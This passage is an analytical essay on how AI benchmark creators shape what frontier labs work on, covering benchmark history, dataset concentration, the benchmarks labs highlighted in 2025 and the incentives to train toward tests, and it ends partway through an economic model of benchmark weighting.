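# The power of AI benchmark creators over what frontier labs work on

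## What an AI benchmark is and how benchmarks came to direct research

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems on some ability or property. Researchers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a new method works, and companies cite them when they announce a new model. University groups, nonprofits and companies all create benchmarks. When others adopt a benchmark, its creators help decide what counts as progress, including at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. This gives the creators a form of power, although they usually cannot require anyone to use their benchmark.

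### From a test item to a place in the ranking

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues describe a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent a task and that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset contains the questions and usually the correct answers, and the metric turns a system's answers into a single number. The task, such as recognising objects in photographs, is represented only by the examples that somebody collected. By this definition, a dataset that only its creator uses is not yet a benchmark.

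Take MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use as their example. One test item is a small grey image with the label "7". The system receives the image without the label and outputs a digit. If it outputs 7, the error on this item is 0; if it outputs 1, the error is 1. The error on the whole test is the average over all n images:

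R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the rule that assigns the error. Accuracy is one minus this average. On a test of 10,000 images, a system that misreads 50 has an accuracy of 99.5 percent. A leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, lists it at 99.5, and if no earlier entry did better, it is the new "state of the art". That one image of a seven counts for a hundredth of a percentage point, which can be enough to swap two systems near the top.

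Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which such a score also predicts performance on new digits of the same kind. The builders must not have used the test images in training, the images must be independent samples from one source, and there must be enough of them. Broader claims, such as that the system can read handwriting, need further argument.

Two of the usual ways in which a benchmark wears out or misleads are *saturation* and *contamination*. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent accuracy on MNIST, for example, and researchers regard it as solved. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that a dataset that developers commonly used to train language models contained some test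 examples from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), an English benchmark.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed the list for practical reasons such as licensing trouble and awkward file formats. This left a small set of exercises on single sentences and pairs of sentences. Raji and colleagues question GLUE's construct validity because they say a high score shows skill at those exercises, which is much narrower than general language understanding. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), the creators of many benchmarks that labs highlight when they announce models play down construct validity. They claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly but test mostly science, engineering and above all mathematics.

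*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Raji and colleagues recount that the Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, to inflate its marketing claims. Even without cheating, scores can drift away from ability in a similar way when engineers tune system after system against the same test.

### The funders' test

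AI researchers shared test data well before it had much authority. Around 1960, Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, and Highleyman later offered to mail copies to any laboratory that asked. Orr and Kang report that when the two men tried another team's method on these characters, it was 19.6 percent accurate, compared with the 78.4 percent its inventors had reported. Highleyman considered the collection incomplete and at best a temporary standard, and nobody's grant depended on it.

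Early AI grants depended on reputation. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024), describes how DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency and the field's main funder, gave large sums to a few elite groups with few conditions. MIT alone received $2.2 million in 1963. Programme managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work, and a history commissioned by DARPA describes them watching speakers for perspiration and nervousness. This funding could continue only as long as researchers' promises seemed credible. In the late 1980s, the market for "expert systems", programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, collapsed, and much of the field's money and many of its jobs disappeared.

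Speech recognition research had also collapsed earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. So when Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, wanted to fund speech research in 1985, he needed a way to show what the money had achieved. He proposed a competition in which each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

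His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. The only two entries were a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from BBN Technologies, of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and it won by a wide margin. According to Koch and Peterson, these results showed that a funder's accounting device could settle a scientific dispute that years of argument had left open.

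A 2011 abstract by the linguist Mark Liberman for the American Association for the Advancement of Science says the original motive was insurance against fraud. According to his 2020 lecture slides at the University of Pennsylvania, the organisers published a detailed evaluation plan at the start, the federal standards agency NIST wrote the scoring software, and the final test data stayed secret until the public evaluation. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade.

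In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) credit Wayne's evaluations with restarting funding, and hold that no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time. Kenneth Church was active in the field soon afterwards. Popular accounts sometimes reverse the order. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the 1987 result helped bring on a 25-year funding drought, which is hard to reconcile with Church and Hestness's account.

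DARPA chose the problems, divided them into parts small enough to measure, and decided who could enter. Researchers gave up some of their say over the goals of their field. Some laboratories soon joined the evaluations even without DARPA funding. Church and Hestness recall that few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but most did ten years later. Funders also learned to use benchmarks deliberately to direct research. Raji and colleagues note that NIST put more than 6.5 million dollars into a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 to draw researchers towards a technology that the Department of Defense wanted.

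### ImageNet and the monoculture thesis

ImageNet came from a university group rather than a funder. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published it in 2009, and an annual contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017. At the time of the decisive 2012 contest, it held about 1.3 million images, each labeled with the object it showed, far more than any earlier academic dataset. Li called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision.

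In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network named AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any other entry. Koch and Peterson point out that its design closely resembled that of a 1989 network, scaled up from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. Its developers could train a network that large because they ran it on graphics cards made for video games. Researchers had been building larger networks for some years. ImageNet added enough data to train one and a public comparison that rival camps already accepted, so the gain was plain to people who had no prior sympathy for neural networks. Within a year, the number of publications on deep learning, which uses such many-layered networks, rose sharply.

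Building on this history, Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a science can judge its results. In "organic" evaluation, peers review, cite, copy or ignore a piece of work over a number of years, weighing its accuracy against its simplicity, its cost and how much it explains. In "formal" evaluation, a field chooses one value in advance and measures it the same way for everybody. Most sciences use both, but they argue that AI largely replaced organic evaluation with formal evaluation, and that this change happened to favour deep learning.

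If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest project is to make a small improvement to the current best system. After 2012 that system was a neural network, and the surest way to improve it was to make it bigger and feed it more data, which the field calls scaling. Bigger networks are harder to explain and use more electricity, but neither drawback lowered anyone's place on a leaderboard. And since nobody could explain the networks well, peers had less to judge apart from the score. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls this a "symbiosis", because benchmarks rewarded deep learning, which in turn made the alternatives to benchmarks harder to practise. Scaling is also expensive, so the power to set the agenda passed to the technology companies. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an epistemic monoculture, a field with one research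 programme and one measure of success.

They interviewed 45 people from universities, industry and government, including the DARPA and NIST staff who introduced the tests. They also read archives, including the papers of the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. Finally, they searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches to AI, and estimated how quickly each approach was producing papers over time. Deep learning's output began rising sharply in 2013, while the other four approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

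The paper counts are good evidence of when the field narrowed but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused the narrowing, because cheap graphics processors, data from the internet and corporate money all arrived in the same years, as Koch and Peterson stress. Researchers had also competed on benchmarks for some 25 years before 2012, while several families of methods flourished side by side, each in fashion for a time. Koch and Peterson explain that data and computers were then too limited for any one family to get far ahead, and that reviewers still cared about theory. If so, benchmarking narrows a field only when one method can turn money into higher scores more dependably than its rivals. That thesis is more modest, but the evidence supports it better. It also fits an older case that Raji and colleagues cite. In the 1960s chess served AI as a common test, and researchers concentrated on the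 search techniques that won at chess and neglected other problems.

A simpler explanation is that deep learning crowded out its competitors because it worked. Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 network, argued along these lines when two colleagues complained in 2017 that the field had turned into alchemy. He replied that avoiding methods that work, just because no theory explains them, is like looking for lost keys under the street light when you dropped them somewhere else. Koch and Peterson do not really dispute deep learning's success, but they think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than basic science does.

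### Weak foundations, real progress

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all the complaints against them, including that they serve industry, but he is puzzled that they worked. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test data locked away, because people who see their scores repeatedly will start to fit their systems to the test. Researchers put the data on the internet instead. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and each may have involved many unreported trials.

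A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but benchmarks of this kind were surprisingly reliable for judging which of two models was better. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, which in turn carry over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

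This is a strong answer to the claim that the progress of those years was an illusion, but a weaker one to Koch and Peterson. Hardt's evidence comes from models that people built while ImageNet dominated the field, and a stable ranking of those models doesn't show how well the neglected approaches would have done with the same investment.

Hardt also doubts that benchmarks' past good fortune will continue. Language models train on huge, barely filtered collections of web text, so a worse model may outrank a better one because its training data happened to prepare it for the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing. When a benchmark merges many tasks into one ranking, adding a few poor models to the comparison can also change the order at the top. Yet rankings have kept their authority even as they have become less reliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka,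 borrowing a phrase from Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), call benchmarking the "iron rule" of the field, meaning that researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the state of the art.

### Who draws the lines

Orr and Kang compare benchmarking with sport. The lines on a basketball court determine which shots earn two points and which earn three, and because the lines are the same on every court, a win in Toronto is comparable with a win in New Orleans. Benchmarks give AI systems a similar common standard, so the people who create them decide what counts as winning. Players will also use any tactic the rules allow. In a 1981 cricket match, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie, and the Australian bowler rolled it along the ground so that the batsman could not hit it far. This was legal at the time, and the authorities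 later banned it.

Their example from computing is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 the film rental company offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' ratings by 10 percent, and about 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms and met the target exactly as Netflix had written it, but Netflix never deployed it. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company had moved into streaming and cared more about what people watched than about how they rated it.

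Benchmark creators lack the power of cricket's authorities, who can change a rule for everyone. Orr and Kang explain that a dataset in AI usually becomes a benchmark informally. One team picks it, perhaps for convenience, the team's model becomes famous, and later teams must report results on the same data if they want to claim an advance. The creator designs the test, but other people decide whether to use it. DARPA could use grants to get researchers to adopt its benchmarks. A university group has no such influence over a company that can spend billions and write its own tests, even though datasets from only about 12 institutions account for half or more of all dataset use in machine learning, as Bernard Koch told AIhub. Who has this power over the frontier labs now, and what is left out when labs compete on the properties that somebody has managed to turn into a score?

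## Who makes the benchmarks that frontier labs report

The figure of about 12 institutions comes from a 2021 study by Koch, Denton and colleagues. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* traced the datasets used in machine learning papers to the people who introduced them. The figure gives some support to the idea that a few academics set the tests for everyone else. But the study predates ChatGPT and covers only research papers. A frontier lab announcing a new model has different reasons for choosing its tests than a doctoral student writing a paper, and good evidence on the labs' choices appeared only in 2026.

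### Dataset use in research papers

Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset usages in a study by Bernard Koch, who later developed the monoculture thesis with Peterson, and three colleagues, two of them at Google. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that recorded which papers used which datasets. After cleaning the records, they had 43,140 usages of 1,933 datasets, counting a paper once for each dataset it used. They credited each dataset to the institution of the introducing paper's last author, who in this field is usually the head of the research group.

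To measure how uneven this was, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every dataset gets the same amount of use and approaches 1 when a single dataset gets all of it. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and x̄ is the average over n datasets, then:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of datasets and counts each pair twice. Suppose that papers use five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times, an average of 20. The differences within the ten pairs add up to 250, or 500 when counted twice, and the denominator is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, so G is 0.50. With five datasets, G cannot exceed 0.80, its value when one dataset has all 100 usages. Koch and colleagues therefore multiply G by n/(n − 1), here 5/4, which gives 0.625 for the example and 1 when one dataset has all the usages.

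The same coefficient, calculated for institutions instead of datasets, rose over the years to more than 0.80. For comparison, the paper gives income coefficients of about 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures.

When Koch and colleagues relaxed their rule about which usages to count, nine institutions, some of them companies, accounted for half the total. In order, they were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. One famous dataset could probably raise an institution's rank considerably. ImageNet came from Princeton, where Fei-Fei Li then worked, and the MNIST digits came from researchers at AT&T.

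Researchers also often used datasets built for other tasks. In more than half of the research areas in the study, such datasets accounted for at least 57.8 percent of dataset use. Only 7.49 percent of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. The creators of a popular dataset could therefore influence work on problems they had not had in mind. This reuse was much rarer in language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and dataset use was also becoming concentrated more slowly there. Koch and colleagues suggest that text datasets may be easier to put together.

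*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found a similar imbalance in later data from the same catalogue. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 percent were used in as many papers as the other 78 percent combined. Over all years, the top 10 percent matched the rest. About half of the language benchmarks had results from fewer than three different dates, which means many creators built benchmarks that almost no one used.

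Ott and colleagues also compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few people had used. Of the popular datasets, 35 percent had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the others. A famous group may attract users by its name, or it may have the money to build a better dataset, but samples this small can't separate these explanations. Across all 40 datasets, 33 had a first or last author in a public or academic institution and 11 had one in a company (some had both), so universities and public institutes did most of this work at the time.

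### What labs highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines developers' announcements instead of papers. It covers 11 developers, chosen partly by their models' standing in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Seven were Western (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers manually reviewed the blog posts and press releases for 139 model releases in 2025 and recorded 231 different benchmarks. Twenty-seven of the releases highlighted no benchmarks.

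The three researchers counted a benchmark as highlighted only if the announcement named it and showed a score in a main table or figure, according to the documentation for their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*. They left out system cards, the longer technical documents where labs usually put their safety results, and none of the 231 benchmarks tests for safety. Their data therefore describe what labs chose to advertise, which may be a small part of what the labs measure internally.

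A simple count of releases would favour the tastes of whichever company released the most models. To avoid this, Baack and colleagues gave each benchmark a popularity score, the geometric mean of two numbers:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

For example, a benchmark that nine developers highlight in a total of 16 releases scores √(9 × 16) = 12. One that appears in 32 releases, all from two developers, scores only √(2 × 32) = 8.

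AIME 2025, that year's edition of an American mathematics contest for school students, was the most popular benchmark of 2025 by this score. It appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements analysed, compared with 24.5 percent for the tenth most frequent benchmark and 16.0 percent for the fifteenth. So no benchmark creator had nearly as much influence over developers as ImageNet's creators had over computer vision.

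Most of the other benchmarks reached few developers. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Roughly 55 appeared in announcements from three or more developers. A creator whose test appears only in one company's announcements has influenced that company at most, and sometimes the company wrote the test. Baack and colleagues mainly complain that this lack of overlap makes models hard to compare. It also means that a creator's benchmark can be good enough for a frontier lab to advertise without becoming a common standard.

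Benchmarks also tend to stay popular only briefly. Of those in the 2025 announcements, 71.9 percent were no more than about three years old, and 28.1 percent came out in 2025. In Koch and colleagues' data, eight datasets had more than 500 usages each: six image collections (ImageNet, MNIST, COCO, CelebA, KITTI and Cityscapes) and two text datasets (SQuAD and Penn Treebank). None of these 2021 leaders is among the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025, partly because frontier labs now sell general-purpose language models and have little reason to advertise a score for labelling photographs.

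### Authors and benchmarks

Baack and colleagues also recorded where benchmark authors worked. Companies employed 43.9 percent, universities 39.0 percent and nonprofits 10.1 percent. For benchmarks published in 2025, companies employed 49.3 percent and universities 33.0 percent. Among authors based in the West, companies employed 52.3 percent overall and 64.5 percent for the 2025 benchmarks. Baack and colleagues conclude that labs increasingly highlight tests from industry.

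These percentages are calculated per author, so a paper with many authors counts more than a paper with few. If five university benchmarks had four authors each and one company benchmark had 30, companies would employ 60 percent of the authors but have made only one of the six benchmarks. Part of the apparent shift to industry could come from companies putting longer author lists on their papers.

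*Humanity's Last Exam* is the hardest case for this way of counting. It consists of very difficult, mostly academic questions from over a hundred subjects. The first version of the paper (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists an organising team of 19 people. Ten did the work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and nine at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. The paper also lists nearly 1,000 contributors who wrote the questions, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

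The main finding depends on which of these people count as authors. Baack and colleagues state that 198 authors, or 8.1 percent of the total, had more than one affiliation, so their dataset must contain about 2,440 authors. Around 950 of those would be academics and 1,070 would work in industry. If a single benchmark added another 1,000 authors, all of them academics, the university share would rise from 39 to about 57 percent and the industry share would drop to about 31 percent, reversing the finding.

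That probably did not happen. According to the documentation, when a paper separated its core contributors from people in other roles, the researchers kept only the core contributors. Under this rule, *Humanity's Last Exam* adds 19 people, less than 1 percent of the total, and barely changes the shares.

The rule also makes sense for finding out who has influence. The organisers decided what kind of exam the contributors would write questions for. Phan and colleagues wanted questions with one short answer that a program could mark, and they emphasised mathematics. They tested each proposed question on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Expert reviewers then reviewed the rest, and the organisers took part in the final approval. A historian who sent in one question about a Roman inscription had no say in any of this. When *Nature* published the work in January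 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the byline had only three names: the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors.

The count also apparently includes no authors for AIME 2025, the most popular benchmark of the year, because the dataset lists no paper for it. Given these problems, it is safer to look at the leading benchmarks one at a time.

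### The fifteen most popular benchmarks

Four of the fifteen benchmarks belong to one family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer choices, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU into other languages. *Humanity's Last Exam* is an informal successor, since Phan and colleagues justify it by pointing out that models already score over 90 percent on MMLU. MMMU is a separate project with college-level questions that involve images. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and SimpleQA has short factual questions.

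Three of the fifteen benchmarks test programming. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems so that models cannot have trained on all of them. SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix bugs in real software, and Aider Polyglot uses exercises in several programming languages. IF-Eval checks whether a model follows simple instructions, such as a minimum number of words. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and the remaining three, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, are math competitions.

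For each benchmark, the table gives the year it first appeared, two ranks from Baack and colleagues, and the first and last authors if it has a paper. The "closed" rank covers only models with private weights, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is the better guide to most frontier labs.

| Rank | Benchmark | Lead creators | Institutions | Year | Closed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | Contest organisers | Mathematical Association of America | 2025 | 3 |
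| 2 | GPQA Diamond | David Rein, Samuel Bowman | New York University, Cohere, Anthropic | 2023 | 1 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Naman Jain, Ion Stoica | UC Berkeley, MIT, Cornell | 2024 | 14 |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Yubo Wang, Wenhu Chen | Waterloo, Toronto, Carnegie Mellon | 2024 | 16 |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | Contest organisers | Mathematical Association of America | 2024 | 5 |
| 6 | MMMU | Xiang Yue, Wenhu Chen | Waterloo, Ohio State and others | 2023 | 2 |
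| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Carlos Jimenez, Karthik Narasimhan (original); OpenAI staff (Verified) | Princeton, Chicago; OpenAI | 2023; 2024 | 4 |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Jason Wei, William Fedus | OpenAI | 2024 | 7 |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Long Phan, Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | 2025 | 6 |
| 10 | MMLU | Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley and others | 2020 | 35 |
| 11= | MATH | Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley, Chicago | 2021 | 24 |
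| 11= | MMMLU | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | 2024 | 8 |
| 13= | Aider Polyglot | Paul Gauthier | Independent programmer | 2024 | 8 |
| 13= | IF-Eval | Jeffrey Zhou, Le Hou | Google, Yale | 2023 | 24 |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | Student organisers | Harvard and MIT | 2025 | 18 |

SWE-bench Verified has two sets of creators, so it can be dated in two ways. A group at Princeton and the University of Chicago published the original SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI then worked with them to select 500 tasks that human programmers had checked, and released this subset as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Baack and colleagues treat it as a 2025 benchmark and describe it as by far the most widely adopted of that year. If it is dated to 2023 instead, the most widely adopted 2025 benchmark is *Humanity's Last Exam*, the runner-up in their data.

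Dan Hendrycks worked on three of the fifteen benchmarks, more than anyone else. He led MMLU and MATH as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and was running the Center for AI Safety by the time of *Humanity's Last Exam*. MMLU-Pro and MMMLU reuse MMLU's questions, so he contributed directly or indirectly to five. Mantas Mazeika co-wrote MMLU and helped organise *Humanity's Last Exam*. Wenhu Chen's group at Waterloo produced MMMU and MMLU-Pro, which share five authors. Berkeley researchers worked on three of the benchmarks, but LiveCodeBench came from a different team than MMLU and MATH.

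The rankings also differ between Western and Chinese developers, so no single group of benchmark creators is followed equally by all of them. GPQA Diamond ranks first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU ranks second in the West and thirtieth in China, while LiveCodeBench ranks sixth in the West and first in China.

### Borrowed contests

The most popular AI benchmark is the AIME, an exam written to find students for the Mathematical Association of America's national olympiad. It happens to work well for testing language models because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can mark at once. The organisers also write new questions every year, so a model that finished training before the exam can't have memorised the answers. HMMT, a tournament that students at Harvard and MIT run for school pupils, has similar advantages.

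The people who write these contests have no meaningful influence over AI. They did not choose mathematics as a measure of machine intelligence, and they never asked a lab to report a score. AI developers and researchers made the AIME the year's most popular benchmark by choosing to use it, and lab staff can switch to another contest without consulting anybody.

Borrowed and purpose-built tests overlap. The Berkeley group took the problems in MATH from school competitions, including the AIME, but it selected and sorted them and published them as a test for machines. Gauthier took the tasks for Aider Polyglot from Exercism, a website where people learn to program. In both cases someone in AI deliberately chose what to measure in models and how to score it, which the Mathematical Association of America did not do with the AIME.

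### How few, and how academic

Without the AIME and HMMT, twelve purpose-built tests remain, and three groups made eight of them. Hendrycks and various colleagues made MMLU, MATH and *Humanity's Last Exam*. The Waterloo group made MMMU and MMLU-Pro, and OpenAI made SimpleQA, MMMLU and the Verified version of SWE-bench. But these tests come only from the top of a list of 231 benchmarks, and the top changes fast. MMLU, the oldest of the fifteen, had already fallen to thirty-fifth place for closed models in 2025, and the 2026 list will probably be different again.

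The word "academic" is harder to defend, because universities led only six of the twelve benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, MMLU and MATH. Academics also built the original SWE-bench. OpenAI and Google made SimpleQA, MMMLU and IF-Eval, a nonprofit and a company made *Humanity's Last Exam* together, and one programmer wrote Aider Polyglot. The universities' share is about half, close to the estimate from the flawed count of authors.

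The academic share is even smaller among closed models. Nine of the fifteen benchmarks rank eighth or higher for these models, and only two of those nine, GPQA Diamond and MMMU, come from university-led teams. GPQA's author list includes people who also worked at Cohere and Anthropic, which both develop models. The other four university-led benchmarks rank fourteenth or lower for closed models. They rank high overall because of open-weight models, which made up 94 of the 139 releases and often came from Chinese developers.

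The academic benchmarks that frontier labs report come from a few small teams. Several members of these teams have since joined organisations that build or test the models, or already had ties to them. The teams supply a large share of the benchmarks that labs choose from, but a lab that dislikes the options can use a school contest as a test or write its own.

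## How a benchmark changes what a lab works on

Benchmark creators influence a frontier lab's research only if scores affect decisions while the lab is still developing a model. If the lab just runs popular benchmarks on a finished model and advertises the best results, they have influenced only its marketing. The usual account of how benchmarks affect research has four steps: rival labs report scores on a benchmark, customers and investors compare them, managers make the score a team's goal, and the team builds or buys training material that resembles the test. Outsiders can check the first and last steps because labs publish their scores and some of their training methods. The evidence for the two middle steps is mostly anecdotal.

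### From a rival's score to a training task

Baack and colleagues' count of 2025 announcements is evidence that labs report some of the same scores. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that labs "love to list" when they release a model. If a lab leaves out a score that all its rivals report, readers may suspect that its own is low. This pressure to report a score can apply to only a few benchmarks, though, because most of those in the count appeared in only one developer's announcements.

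Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, expects benchmarks to stay important despite their flaws because customers want a quick way to compare models. In a conference talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, a speaker named Heiner said that people need time and expertise to judge a benchmark's methods, but not to recognise a popular leaderboard. As a result, people treat popularity as a sign of validity. Heiner admitted to being no better than other people at judging a benchmark without inspecting it in detail. These are the opinions of people who work with benchmarks, and neither of them measured what customers buy.

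The effect of benchmarks on investors is even harder to observe, because share prices and funding rounds have many causes. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, connects AI financing with how "mineable" AI benchmarks are.

Labs seldom publish the targets they give their teams, but AI developers do have a word for working towards a score. "Hill-climbing" means repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that raise its score. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers know much more clearly how to do it than how to create meaningful benchmarks. If so, good benchmarks are scarcer than the skill of raising scores on them, which should give their creators some influence. Adamczewski similarly argues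 that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable.

The market for training material is large. Labs buy tasks from outside experts, and some of these tasks are training environments, in which a model makes many attempts and a program or another model grades each one. Training then reinforces whatever led to good grades. According to The AI Corner's newsletter article *What the Task Economy Actually Trades*, the annualised revenue of Mercor, the leading company in this market, passed $1 billion in February 2026 and $2 billion by June. In Heiner's hypothetical estimate, an engineer who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour, so a programming task that takes 60 hours to write costs $15,000, and a thousand such tasks cost $15 million.

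The revenue figures show how much labs spend on practice tasks, but not why they choose them. A lab might pay doctors to write medical problems because a benchmark tests medicine, or because it wants to sell to hospitals.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that operate a computer by typing commands, the skill that the Terminal-Bench benchmark tests. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The paper is evidence that developers train models on the kind of work a benchmark contains while trying to keep its actual questions out of the training data.

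### Practice without the questions

A developer who knows that a popular benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions can add thousands more of them to the training data. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper, *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*. It differs from contamination because the model never trains on the benchmark's own questions. No rule forbids it, and a search for copied questions will not detect it.

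Preparing models for a benchmark makes their scores harder to interpret. Suppose one model scores 70 percent on a science test and another scores 60, but only the first has practised multiple-choice questions. If both then practise on the same material and score 72, the original gap came from preparation. If the first still leads by ten points, it is probably the better model. Hardt therefore proposes giving every model the same practice before a test. Without that step, scores on a new benchmark may rise after publication because developers have started preparing for it, even if their models have improved little at anything else.

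What a model learns from such practice depends on how the creator built the test. shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* asks creators to imagine a model trained on enough similar examples to score 90 percent, and to consider what it still could not do. In many multiple-choice tests, the creators made up the wrong answers, and the right one stands out. shash42 and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer choices alone. They also found that a model can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, without the images. A lab that trained hard for a test whose right answers stand out might get a model that was mainly good at spotting them.

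Creators also have a reason to make their tests look hard. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, advises making scores low at launch. One way is to discard every question that a current model answers correctly, as Phan and colleagues did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. In shash42's example of what can go wrong, a model answers 70 percent of the draft questions correctly, and the creator keeps only the 30 percent it missed, so it scores zero on the published test. A second model that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently of the first will score about 70 percent, a gain of about 70 points with no improvement in ability. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still gives labs an easy gain to advertise.

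### What a rational lab would do

Economists have long studied how employees respond when their pay depends on a few measurable parts of their job. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied that theory to benchmarks. In their model, a benchmark designer publishes a score that combines several kinds of task, and a lab decides how much effort to put into each kind. In the simplest case, each sort of effort improves only one kind of task. Ignoring luck, the lab then maximises

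Σ vₖaₖ − ½ Σ cₖaₖ²

where aₖ is its effort on task k, vₖ the weight of that task in the score, and cₖ how costly the effort is. The best choice is aₖ = vₖ/cₖ. Suppose a benchmark gives programming and office work a weight of ½ each, and effort on office work costs four times as much. The lab puts in 0.5 units of effort on programming and 0.125 on office work. If the designer drops office work from the benchmark, the lab stops working on it altogether, however much society would gain from it.

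A simple average therefore directs labs to whatever is cheapest to improve, even if the designer considers every task equally important. Haupt and colleagues also derive the weight that would serve society best. For a single task, it is

v* = xw/(x + rs)

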